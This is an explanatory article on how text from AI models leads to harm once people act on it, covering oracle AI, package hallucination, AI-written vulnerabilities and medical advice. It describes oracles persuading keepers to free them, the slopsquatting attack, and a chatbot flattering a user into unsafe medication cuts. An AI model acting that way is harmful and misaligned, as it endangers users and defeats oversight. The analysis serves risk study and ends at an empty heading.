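# Text outputs that humans act on as a channel for AI-caused harm

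## How text from a model becomes action in the world

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It can write a command to delete a folder, but the folder isn't deleted until a person or another program runs the command. Developers often connect the model to software that executes its commands, sends its emails or moves a mouse pointer. The result is an agent, a system that can itself take actions. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between the model, which generates outputs; the agent, which adds a mechanism for choosing and executing actions; and the deployed service, which adds permissions, infrastructure and an organisation with responsibilities. A change of configuration can move the same model from a chat window, where it can only produce text, into an agent that can act in many ways.

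A text-only restriction is a rule or design under which a model's sole output is text for a person to read, with no tools, accounts or devices of its own. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, distinguishes perception tools, which fetch data, and reasoning tools, which analyse it, from action tools, which edit files, send emails or steer drones. According to the study, an agent without action tools has limited direct impact. A text-only restriction goes further and excludes all three kinds. It also requires a human reader. If software reads the model's answer and rejects a loan application because of it, the text has become a control signal and the restriction no longer holds, even though the model is the same. OpenAI adopted something close to a text-only restriction after a security incident in 2026, when it paused the use of its frontier models in research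 clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

### Oracles and the hope behind them

Philosophers were calling an AI confined in this way an "oracle" well before chatbots were common. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. (Computer scientists also use the word for a black box that solves a decision problem instantly, as the online reference work Arbital points out.) The term describes the AI's job rather than its output channel, so an oracle and a text-only AI are not always the same thing. A model that drafts a contract or writes a payroll program on request may be restricted to text, but it does more than answer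 questions.

The hope behind an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, is that a person takes every action and can decline to. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early paper, contrasts the oracle with a "genie", which carries out its owner's wishes, and a "sovereign", which acts on its own goals. The paper gives two main reasons for preferring the oracle. The first is that a confined system without access to a manufacturing base has far fewer ways to escape physically. The second is that people who agree on nothing else could agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately, whereas a safe autonomous AI would need somebody's values specified in detail. The paper frames this difference in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest full description of a thing, since human values take much longer to describe than "stay put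 and answer accurately". That comparison probably makes building a safe oracle look easier than it is. Ten accurate advisers on whether to sell a house will each mention a different set of true facts, and choosing which facts to mention involves values.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that lacks agency, which they define as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. One component would generate theories to explain data, and another would answer questions with explicit probabilities. They argue that understanding is intrinsically safer than acting. But one use they foresee is a guardrail that estimates the harm in another AI's proposed action and decides whether to allow it. If software enforces that decision before any person reads it, the system falls outside a text-only restriction even though it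 is non-agentic by their definition.

### The objection that answers are acts

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. But even answers affect the world, because people usually ask questions in order to act on what they learn. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

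*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes three routes by which an oracle's output could lead to harm. An oracle with its own aims could persuade its keepers to release it. It could give them brilliant technology with a fault that nobody can detect. Or people could come to depend on it so heavily that they dare not switch it off, whatever it does. The paper cites role-plays as evidence on persuasion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played the boxed AI and argued with people who would receive $10 if they kept him in. Three of the five let him out. Five games with $10 at stake are weak evidence about a decision with real stakes, but they do show that argument alone can work.

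One response is to restrict the answers a system can give. An oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would need much longer to persuade anyone, as the same paper notes. But ten such replies can still encode any of 59,049 (3^10) messages, and even a truthful "yes" to whether a line of research will pay off directs money and people toward it. The restriction also makes the system less useful. Arbital describes an extreme case, a system that could safely report whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, but says nobody knows how to use it to save the world.

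The objection holds even if the system has no wish to escape. *Dreams of Friendliness*, an essay on a discussion forum, applies it to a system that merely "wants to answer questions". The concern is optimisation, the search through a vast range of possibilities for whatever scores best. If the search gives no weight to consequences that matter to the person asking, an answer can score best despite side effects that person would have ruled out at once.

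How much harm this channel adds depends on how a system selects its answers. If it selects them for the results they lead to in the world, it is in effect acting through its readers. If training has only taught it to predict text or satisfy a human rater, it may not select answers this way, but it will still produce wrong answers that people follow.

None of this makes an unrestricted system the better choice. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls oracles strictly safer than general AIs. That holds if people are equally vigilant with both, since the same AI with tools could achieve anything an oracle can achieve by talking, and could use the tools as well. If people check an oracle less carefully because it "only writes", it loses some of this advantage. How far the restriction shrinks a model's effective action space, the range of results it can bring about given how people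 respond, therefore depends partly on how carefully people check what it writes.

### The chain from output to effect

Text from a model affects the world when a person reads it, checks it or doesn't, approves it, and acts on it, sometimes through a machine. The effect may come long after anyone remembers the conversation. Suppose a bookkeeper asks a model for a short program to remove duplicate customer records. The model writes twenty lines of code and a paragraph explaining them. She reads the explanation, skims the code, and may or may not test it on a copy of the records before approving it with a keypress. The computer then runs the program. Three weeks later, a refund goes to the wrong person because the program treated two customers with the same name as one and deleted the second.

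The chain can break at any of these points, which is why a person is kept in it. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a reviewer can break it only if she has evidence she can understand, enough time to weigh it, and both the authority and the practical means to step in. Without these, approval becomes largely a formality. The bookkeeper has the authority and could find the time, but she may lack evidence she can understand, since she cannot read code well enough to see the fault. Even reviewers who have everything they need may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own check would have led them to reject it.

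Approval is a person's decision to carry out, run, sign or pass on what the model wrote, and it can involve more than a yes or no. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) lists what people do with an AI system's output: they press a button to accept it, correct an error in it, edit it to suit themselves, consult a colleague, send it to someone else, or export it as a file or printout. A person can edit an answer and accept it with a flaw still in place. When someone sends or exports the text, it can reach people who never saw the question, may not know that a model wrote the answer, and have less to check it against than the first reader had.

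The later steps are also the hardest to observe. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, rates conversations for "action distortion potential", the extent to which using the AI could lead people into actions that do not express their authentic values. The rating covers only potential and is based on the transcript, which normally ends before the person has acted. The scale also measures how far people hand over their decisions, not how much damage results. Its lowest level includes purely technical help such as writing code, so the conversation that produced the bookkeeper's program would probably score zero even though the program deleted her customer records.

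What does the acting differs with the kind of text:

- **Code.** A computer acts. One approval can set off thousands of operations, faster than anyone could follow, and the person may never have understood what she approved. Many coding tools now run what they write, which makes them agents, and evidence from those tools bears on the text-only case only in part.
- **Procedures.** A person acts, with her own hands and equipment, one step at a time. She can stop halfway when something looks wrong, provided she knows what wrong looks like. Her skill also limits what the text can achieve.
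- **Documents.** An institution acts. A court, hospital, bank or tax office receives a filing, a note or a form and does what its rules prescribe, and the signature at the bottom tells its staff that someone has already checked.
- **Advice.** A person acts after changing her mind. She sells the shares, stops the medicine or leaves the job, and there may be no separate moment of approval to point to, because accepting the advice and deciding were the same event.

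### Errors, misaligned aims and misuse

Harm can enter this chain through an error or a misaligned aim, and the remedy depends on which. An error is a flaw in an output that serves no aim of the model. The deleted customer is an example, because the program was wrong but the model had no tendency to produce that result. A misaligned aim is a tendency of the model to choose outputs that lead to results its developers and users do not want. A single bad output seldom shows which of the two caused it, since a wrong dosage looks the same either way. A pattern across many outputs might, if the flaws all favour the same kind of result or occur mostly where nobody checks.

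In misuse, the person asking for the text wants to cause harm. Sienicki and Sienicki note that misuse can begin with a system that follows its instructions accurately, so there may be no flaw to find. Human review also stops working as a safeguard, because the reader is checking that the harmful text is correct. Misuse still provides evidence about how much ability text can transfer, which matters for errors and misaligned aims as well. If a novice can complete a laboratory procedure with a model's written instructions but not without them, then text can transfer that much ability, regardless of who intends the harm.

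### A simple product for expected harm

For flawed outputs the chain turns into arithmetic:

harm = outputs × share flawed × share of flaws missed × share of those acted on × mean loss

In a hypothetical case, a model gives 1,000,000 answers, and 1% of them, or 10,000, contain a flaw. Readers miss half of the flaws, which leaves 5,000. They act on a fifth of those, which gives 1,000 harmful acts. If the mean loss is $200, the expected harm is $200,000. Halving any one factor halves the total, but growth in use can cancel out a lower flaw rate. A model with a tenth of the flaw rate that gives ten times as many answers would still lead to 1,000 harmful acts.

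Each share is conditional on the ones before it. If F is "the answer has a flaw", M is "the reader misses it" and A is "the reader acts on it", the expected number of harmful acts among N answers is N × P(F) × P(M given F) × P(A given F and M), and the mean loss is the mean over those acts alone. The product is exact in this form, but it goes wrong when someone fills it with unconditional rates from separate studies. Sienicki and Sienicki warn more generally that multiplying separate probabilities requires showing that they are independent. If people act on a fifth of all answers but on three-fifths of the flawed answers that got past their check, because those look sound, the same 5,000 missed flaws lead to 3,000 harmful acts, whereas using the unconditional rate would give 1,000.

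The mean loss doesn't show how much of the damage comes from rare disasters. If 999 of the 1,000 acts cost $100 each and the last one costs $10 million, the mean is about $10,100, which is far from the cost of any single act. A programme that prevented the 999 small losses would eliminate nearly all the losses by number but save only about 1% of the money.

A model can also make the same error for many people at once. If each answer is right or wrong independently of the others, the number of harmful acts will stay close to 1,000. Suppose instead that all 1,000,000 people ask the same question, and there is a 1% chance that the model gets it wrong for everyone. The expected number is still 1,000, but there is a 99% chance of no harmful acts and a 1% chance of roughly 100,000. A widely used model is closer to this second case than a million separate human advisers would be.

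The share of flawed answers is the easiest part to estimate, at least for questions that people can eventually solve themselves. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends picking answers at random for exhaustive testing, and picking them only after the system has replied, so that it cannot tell which ones will be tested. The paper argues that a thousand clean answers would give a pretty good estimate of the system's trustworthiness. This is reasonable for errors, although a thousand clean results are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a flaw rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 flawed answers in a million. But that margin is too wide to rule out a misaligned aim. If the system needs only one bad answer in a million to get its result, a random test of a thousand has one chance in a thousand of including it.

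## Generated code that people run

Code takes effect more directly than any other kind of text. Someone who takes bad advice still has to work out how to follow it, and may follow only half of it. A computer runs a program exactly as written, including the parts nobody intended, and with the permissions of whoever started it. If an administrator pastes a model's script into a terminal, the script can delete anything she could delete. The damage can also come months later, if a faulty line in a working program runs only on 29 February or only when a stranger sends an unusual request.

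Much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents. They use the same kind of model as chat assistants, so the flaws in their code are a reasonable guide to the flaws in code from a chat window. The evidence is less useful for predicting what happens after the code is written, because an agent can install packages, react to an error message and try again.

### One snippet from request to deployment

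A developer at a small hotel might ask a chatbot for a web page where guests can look up their invoices, and get back sixty lines of Python with four flaws. The code depends on a PDF package that does not exist. It protects logins with the secret key "change-me", a placeholder common in tutorials. It displays any invoice whose number appears in the web address, without checking whose invoice it is. It also doesn't limit how many invoices a single request can fetch.

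She copies the code and installs what it needs. If nobody has registered the invented package's name, the installer reports an error within seconds. If someone has registered it, the installation succeeds, and any malicious code in the package can run on her computer before she has tested anything.

She then tests the page by logging in as a guest and typing an invoice number, and she gets the right invoice. A test like this would reveal a crash or a wrong total but not the other three flaws, because they all leave the intended use working. Theori, a security company, found the same pattern in 28 apps that it built with coding agents and then attacked. According to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026), exposed secrets such as default keys made up close to half of the critical findings, and a check that covers only whether the program works won't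 find them.

Next she merges the code into the hotel's shared codebase. Many teams run automatic scanners at this point, and a colleague may read the change, with varying success. A scanner can often spot the key, because the whole flaw is on one line. The missing ownership check is harder to spot, because no single line is wrong and the rule it breaks applies across the whole system. In Theori's apps, flaws that let users reach other people's data made up 11% of findings in the small builds and 28% in a large rewritten content management system.

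Once the page is online, visitors can trigger the remaining flaws. On the first busy weekend, the missing limit might lead to a frozen server or a large bill. This type of flaw, resource exhaustion, was the most common in Theori's apps, at 21% of findings. Andrew Wesie, the company's chief technology officer, explains that avoiding it requires knowing how many requests a service should expect, and that number often appears nowhere in the code. A chatbot can't look it up, so the developer would have to think to mention it. The ownership flaw may go unnoticed until a curious guest changes one digit in the web address.

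### Packages that do not exist

The PDF package is an example of package hallucination, in which generated code names a software package that does not exist. Programmers routinely download packages written by others from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, usually with a one-line command. Anyone with an email address can register a package name on either registry for free, and neither reviews first-time uploads (Churilov, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026).

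Attackers can exploit an ordinary model error, which is recommending software packages that don't exist. An attacker asks popular models thousands of coding questions, collects the nonexistent package names from the answers, and registers malicious packages under those names. A developer who later asks a similar question may be given one of the names and install the package, which runs the attacker's code. The attacker doesn't have to contact the developer or break into the AI company, and the attack doesn't require the model to have a misaligned aim. Churilov estimates that collecting the names costs about $1,160. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to a note in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

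Joseph Spracklen and colleagues made the baseline measurement of how often models name software packages that don't exist, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), the rate across all 16 models was 19.7%, and the models invented 205,474 different names.

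Those rates are now out of date. In April 2026 Churilov ran the same prompts, nearly 40,000, on five newer models. The share of package mentions that referred to nonexistent packages ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group, had a rate of 4.80%, so the large 2024 gap between open and proprietary models has closed among leading models, though smaller open models may still lag. The lowest rate has barely changed since 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo had the best result at 3.59%.

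These figures come from the fourth version of the paper, dated November 2026. Churilov originally compared the names with lists from 2025, but for this version queried the live registries in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Churilov also stopped counting many cases where the code was right but the package is registered under another name. For example, a Python program that uses the package opencv-python correctly imports it as cv2. These corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

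Churilov's study tested only text answers from models without tools, and left out agents that could look up a package before naming it. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the models may have been trained on them, which would make the measured hallucination rates too low. Rarer mismatches between package names and import names still count as hallucinations, which inflates the rates.

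A rate per mention understates the problem for larger programs, because they name several packages. If 4% of mentions are of packages that do not exist, and mentions are independent, then 18.5% of programs that name five packages (1 − 0.96^5) would include at least one that does not exist.

But the mentions may well not be independent. Invented names probably cluster in programs for unusual tasks, where the model has fewer real examples to draw on. Suppose nine programs in ten contain no invented names, and each mention in the tenth has a 40% chance of being invented. The average is still 4% per mention, but only 9.2% of programs contain an invented name. If invented names always came five at a time, that share would fall to 4%, and if no program contained more than one, it would rise to 20%. There is some evidence of clustering. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, ran a small open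 model on 300 prompts and found that it kept producing suspect names on 0 to 10% of routine coding tasks, compared with 40 to 73% of prompts written to elicit them.

Churilov also found that only 2.15% to 3.39% of answers contained an invented package. That is far below the 18.5% for a program with five packages, largely because most answers named few packages. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned invented packages 1,098 times, which was 3.63% of its package mentions. That implies about 30,000 mentions in nearly 40,000 answers, or fewer than one per answer on average. In general, most replies to a programming question use fewer than five packages.

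An attacker gains most from names that recur. Churilov found 104 names that all five models produced, so registering one of them could reach customers of several AI companies. More than half of the 104 differ from a real package by a single character. Outsiders cannot register all of them. When Churilov disclosed an earlier version of the list, the security firm Socket judged that an outsider could register 12 of the 18 npm names on it, and PyPI's security team judged that an outsider could register 41 of the Python names.

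So far, few people have registered invented package names. Of 2,282 such names, 25 (roughly 1%) had an owner about six months later. The list of shared names had been online by mistake since 30 April, which let Churilov test whether publishing names leads more people to register them. One of 104 published names gained an owner, as did 24 of 2,178 unpublished ones. In the closest matched comparison, the 95% interval rules out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but with so few names the study could reliably have detected only a jump to about 10.5%. At least one of the 25 packages carried malware. The models also still suggest at least 23 names that attackers had used to distribute malware before the registries removed it.

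For now, most invented names probably cause only an error message and a few minutes' delay for the developer. But 1% of names could account for more than 1% of mentions, since a sensible attacker would register the names that models repeat most often. An estimate of harm would also need to include how many developers install a package of this kind and how much it harms them, and Churilov measured neither.

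### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code

Other security flaws give no error message at installation and can reach the public. A group at Georgia Tech tries to count those that do by searching public databases of exploitable flaws, such as CVE, and checking whether an AI tool wrote the faulty code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 cases in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* adds that the group had found only about 18 cases in seven months of 2025. Of the 74 cases found by the time it was written, it rates 14 as critical and 25 as high severity.

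The series stops there. Georgia Tech SSLab's public dashboard, *Vibe Security Radar*, lists 78 cases and its coverage ends on 24 March 2026, so March is incomplete. *Vibe Coding*, an article published after mid-July in the Italian magazine *Panorama*, gives the same total and end date.

To attribute a vulnerability, the researchers first find the commit (a recorded change to a project's code) that fixed it. They trace the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced them and check that commit for the signature of an AI tool, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address. If they find one, AI agents go through the project's history to judge whether the generated code caused the vulnerability.

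Cases drop out at each of these steps. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories on the dashboard came with a fix. Many vulnerabilities never receive a public number, and developers can delete the signatures. The open-source project OpenClaw has more than 300 security advisories and relies heavily on AI-written code, but the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases because its developers had removed most of the traces. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the research project, estimates that the real number is five to ten times the count, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. This is an informed guess, extrapolated from projects like OpenClaw.

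The method depends on signatures, so it finds more flaws in code from tools that sign their work. Claude Code tops the list, which Zhao says is mostly because it always leaves a signature, while GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions leave none. Code that a person copies from a chat window has no signature either, unless the person says where it came from. The count is therefore mainly evidence about agents and similar tools, and it misses most flaws that come through the text-only route. Other studies of public code have the same limitation. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) identifies AI-written commits only by the explicit traces that 29 tools left. *LLMVul* (2026), a dataset of generated C and C++ functions, also accepted remarks such as "generated with ChatGPT", but still matched only 2.2% of the 321,000 commits it searched.

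The total is almost certainly too low, but individual entries can still be wrong. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) warns that automatic tracing is unreliable, because tools attribute a flaw to the lines changed in its repair and cannot reliably find the change that introduced it. A missing ownership check, for example, is hard to trace because there is no faulty line.

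People were using much more generated code as the count rose from 6 to 35, so the rise does not mean that the code was getting worse. Zhao estimated that Claude Code alone accounted for over 4% of public GitHub commits in the month before he spoke. Panorama rightly adds that the count does not show that AI produces more vulnerabilities than programmers do. Agents also repair vulnerabilities. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found direct signs of an agent in the fixes for 448 security advisories, nearly all from 2026.

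Figures for later months would be even harder to interpret, because AI systems had become much better at finding existing flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that notable organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July. The June figure was more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model. A higher count after March could reflect worse code, more code or better searching.

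### How generated code compares with human code

Answering Panorama's objection requires comparing AI code with similar human code. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched public projects for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and identified the function or file each comment described. They matched each piece with up to two pieces of human-written code of similar length, in the same language and from the same project, written before the project's first sign of AI use. Their dataset contained 36,855 fragments and 7,471 whole files of probable AI code. They then ran CodeQL, which scans code for known kinds of faults, on both groups.

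The AI code triggered fewer alerts than the human code, 10.04 per thousand lines against 13.56. The rates of high-risk alerts were practically equal, at 0.514 and 0.52. Much of the overall difference came from unused or ineffective code, which accounted for 44.6% of the alerts in AI code and 51.0% in human code. Without those alerts, the overall rates were roughly 5.6 and 6.6. AI code had more high-risk alerts than human code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python.

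This is the closest evidence here to the text-only case, because most of the code came from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and people had chosen, edited and merged it. But it covers only code that someone decided to keep, and developers who label their AI code may be more careful than those who don't. Commits with AI code needed more follow-up work over the next 30 and 90 days than the human-written ones. Flaws may have surfaced late, or people may just have kept developing the code.

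Code tested straight from the model looks worse. Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, gave 18 models programming tasks that covered four kinds of security weakness. According to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, 38% of the results contained a vulnerability, down from 44% in earlier editions, and the two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, passed 73% of the tasks. Most of the improvement came from avoiding cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a page that other people visit. Models can learn to avoid it by recognising a pattern, but they made little progress on flaws that require following data through several functions. The test targets particular weaknesses, so 38% is not the rate for everyday code, and we can't use the difference from the findings of Mao and colleagues to work out how many flaws people remove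 before they merge.

Scanners also report many findings in whole applications built by agents. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, wrote specifications for 100 web applications and had two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, build each one twice, once from a plain request and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. Nobody corrected the resulting 400 applications, and 386 passed a basic check that they would build and start. Scanners reported about 20 findings per application built from a plain request.

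These findings are only scanner warnings, however, and Andročec did not confirm that an attacker could exploit any of them. Theori did test its findings. Its scans of 28 apps produced 8,827 detections, which fell to 434 confirmed flaws, about 15 per app, after the company merged duplicates and built working attacks to check the rest. Neither experiment had human programmers build the same applications, so neither shows whether people would have done better.

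### Automatic checks and what they catch

An agent can run checks on its own code, but if a model is restricted to text output, the person who asked for the code or her employer has to set them up. The simplest check is to look up whether a package exists in the registry. This adds little security for someone about to install the package, because the installer would fail on a missing name anyway. It is more useful for code that will stay in a project for a while, since an attacker could later register the missing name and publish malware under it, after which the check would pass.

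Raj and Sahu added a second check for packages that do exist, based mainly on how many maintainers a package has and whether its page links to GitHub. Of 179 names that their system flagged, about half were already on PyPI, so an existence check alone would have missed them. The benefit is probably smaller than that suggests, because 36 of those flags were for the name "pil", which correct code also imports when it uses Pillow, a legitimate package. An attacker could also add a GitHub link to help a malicious package pass the check.

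When a name failed either check, the system prompted the model again and then switched to a larger one. This raised the share of prompts that produced clean code from 62% to 76%, on a set where about a third were adversarial. Raj and Sahu call the system an agent, but it checks and regenerates text without running the programs. *PackMonitor* describes a method that blocks non-existent names while the model is writing. This should prevent names that nobody has registered, but an attacker who registers a name first can get past any method that relies on the registry.

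Automated functional tests are good at finding crashes and wrong results but much weaker at finding security flaws. If a program lets guests see each other's invoices, a test will catch the flaw only if somebody thinks to log in as one guest and request another's invoice. In BaxBench, a benchmark that Andročec cites, models write the server side of a web application in a single reply, with no tools. Roughly half of the programs that worked correctly were still open to attack.

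Security scanners can find flaws that nobody thought to test for, and their warnings can go back to the model for repair. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write single-file Python programs for 26 prompts. A language model reviewed each program, and the original model rewrote it using the review. Scanner findings fell by 42% on average. They fell by 57% when the model also received the scanners' warnings, but that figure overstates the improvement because the same scanners supplied the warnings and graded the result. Between 15% and 22% of the rewrites contained a new kind of finding, so a repaired program needs another scan. Even with those warnings, a quarter to a third of the programs still had at least one finding. Surikov automated the whole loop, but each program was short enough for a person to paste the warnings into a chat by hand.

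Asking for secure code from the start takes almost no effort. The paragraph in Andročec's experiment included instructions to hash passwords, keep secrets out of the code and let users act only on their own data. It cut scanner findings per application by 35%, with similar results for both agents. Severe findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

The same paragraph roughly doubled the number of packages that each application declared, from about three to more than six. Severe warnings about those packages rose from 198 to 344, although the number of warnings per package did not increase. The agents often treated a security requirement as a feature to build. Among JavaScript applications whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts, 95% included a login or session package, compared with 45% without the paragraph. Much of the added risk came from the choice of package.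 Of the applications that needed these functions, the 12 that used only simpler alternatives had no severe package warnings, while the other 67 averaged about five each. Naming safe packages in the prompt might therefore remove most of the problem, though the sample of 12 is small and Andročec did not assign the packages at random.

Code copied from a chat window is also more likely to include an invented package name when it uses more packages. If each name has a 4% chance of being invented, again assuming independence, the share of programs with at least one invented name rises from 11.5% with three packages to 21.7% with six.

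A security paragraph may not help her as much as it helped the agents. Much of their improvement came from settings for a whole application, such as security headers and cookies, which a short function doesn't have. Andročec reviews earlier studies of single functions, which reached conflicting conclusions about whether such instructions reduce flaws at all. In BaxBench, a general security reminder helped reasoning models but not others. Existing projects are harder still, because someone has already chosen the settings. In SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 requests to add features to real open-source software, only 11.8% of the strongest agent's solutions were secure, and hints about the likely vulnerability did not solve the problem.

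## Step-by-step procedures that people carry out

A person has to carry out every step of a written procedure, such as a recipe, a dosing schedule or a laboratory protocol, whereas a program needs a person only to start it. The person following the procedure supplies the materials and skill, and may notice a bad step. For example, a cook who reads "two cups of salt" in a biscuit recipe will probably stop.

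A faulty script fails in much the same way on 1,000 similar computers. When 1,000 people follow a faulty recipe, some will stop, some will improvise their way past the fault, and others will add mistakes of their own. A bad procedure therefore causes harm less predictably than bad code does. A good procedure is also less certain to work than good code, because people can perform a correct step badly.

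### How a procedure fails

Suppose a man asks a model how to change the rear brake pads on his car. One step in the answer may be wrong and, for example, leave a bolt too loose. He might catch the error by feel or by checking the answer against the car's manual.

The answer may also get every step right but omit a warning. After fitting new brake pads, a driver has to press the brake pedal several times before setting off, because the first press may barely slow the car. Checking each step won't reveal the omission. In *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a medical example in which one of them, who had gallstones, searched for a suitable diet. The AI summary above the search results described a diet that would supposedly get rid of gallstones and cited a Mayo Clinic article, but left out that the article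 called the remedy ineffective and risky.

A step can also be wrong because it fits a different situation. Many newer cars have an electric parking brake, and the older way of pushing the brake piston back can damage it. The model can't see the car, so the man has to mention the electric brake, and he may not know it matters. Patients have the same difficulty. In a trial reported in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), only 43% of people who consulted a chatbot chose the right next step. One of the researchers said people don't know what to tell the model.

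Some effects develop too slowly to notice at first. A badly seated brake pad may wear unevenly for months, and when the brakes start grinding, the man may blame the pads and never think of the instructions.

### The bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a poisoning in which a missing warning, advice suited to a different situation and a slow effect may all have played a part. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, and at first he reported taking no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

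He later explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride). All the literature he could find was about eating less sodium, so he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Doctors once widely prescribed bromide as a sedative, and bromide poisoning, or bromism, may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century.

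His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper limit of the reference range (7.3). He stayed in hospital for three weeks while his symptoms improved. His doctors took him off antipsychotic medication before he left, and he was still stable two weeks later.

The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody knows exactly what he asked or what it answered. He remembered reading that bromide can replace chloride. The doctors think the answer was probably about some other use, such as cleaning. They infer from the dates that he used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, but it doesn't show what answer he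 received. Some press accounts go further than the evidence. Digital Trends, for example, states that ChatGPT told him to swap his table salt for sodium bromide.

If the doctors are right about the cleaning, the sentence he read may have been accurate, and the harm came from applying it to food. Some of the plan was also his own. He had studied nutrition at college and said he got the idea of removing chloride from his reading. He might have found bromide through an ordinary search, although the doctors think a medical expert would have been highly unlikely to mention it to someone looking for a salt substitute.

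He could not easily identify the cause from his symptoms. He had recently noticed acne, tiredness, poor sleep and slight unsteadiness, which all have many other, more common causes. The first blood test was misleading too. The usual test for chloride also reacts to large amounts of bromide, so it showed too much chloride even though he had avoided chloride for three months.

Newer models may not repeat this mistake. In October 2026, for *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question and five common health questions. None repeated the mistake, but Illingworth concluded that the problem now is what the answers leave out. This was one writer's informal test, and he could only approximate the man's question because he did not have the original conversation.

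A larger test of older chatbots also found that nearly half of their answers to health questions were flawed or incomplete, and 19.6% were highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* (2026). The researchers included topics known to attract misinformation, so these rates probably overstate the problem for everyday questions. If models make fewer outright errors but still omit warnings, readers will catch a smaller share of the remaining flaws, because they can look up a suspicious substance but not a warning they have never heard of.

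### When the person notices a problem

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, noticed many warning signs while following a plan from ChatGPT and asked ChatGPT about them. The New York Times obtained her chat logs, and The Indian Express reprinted its report as *When ChatGPT’s medical advice led to tragedy*.

In January 2026 Wan suggested cutting her daily dose of a seizure drug from 400 to 300 milligrams because she hoped to speak more fluently in job interviews. ChatGPT's reply described this as reasonable, and later replies set out schedules for going lower. Within hours, the replies had stopped suggesting that she consult a doctor and instead praised her for managing without a prescription. Her neurologist told the newspaper that he would not have considered reducing the drug for a patient with her history, and that instructing her to do so would have been malpractice.

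Four days into the plan, Wan had trouble understanding what she was reading. The next day she was on her couch and then suddenly found herself in bed. ChatGPT's replies described these episodes as signs that her brain was adjusting. The newspaper counted at least 158 times that she expressed concern about reducing the drug.

She died in February, and Rosenbluth's *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* gives the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents are suing OpenAI and allege that ChatGPT's advice contributed to her death. The cause of death is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it, because she was having a few seizures every month even before she reduced the dose. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, according to Legit.ng's *Family sues OpenAI after ChatGPT advised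 woman to cut epilepsy medication*. The company has withdrawn GPT-4o, the model she used, which critics had called too agreeable.

Whatever a court decides about the cause, the published messages show how a person's own check can fail. Wan repeatedly noticed that something was wrong, but she took her doubts to the system that had written the plan. Its reassurance was not an independent check, because whatever made the plan wrong could also make the reassurance wrong. Her father urged her to listen to her doctor, but the neurologist didn't know about the plan, so could not object to it.

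### Harm that nobody counts

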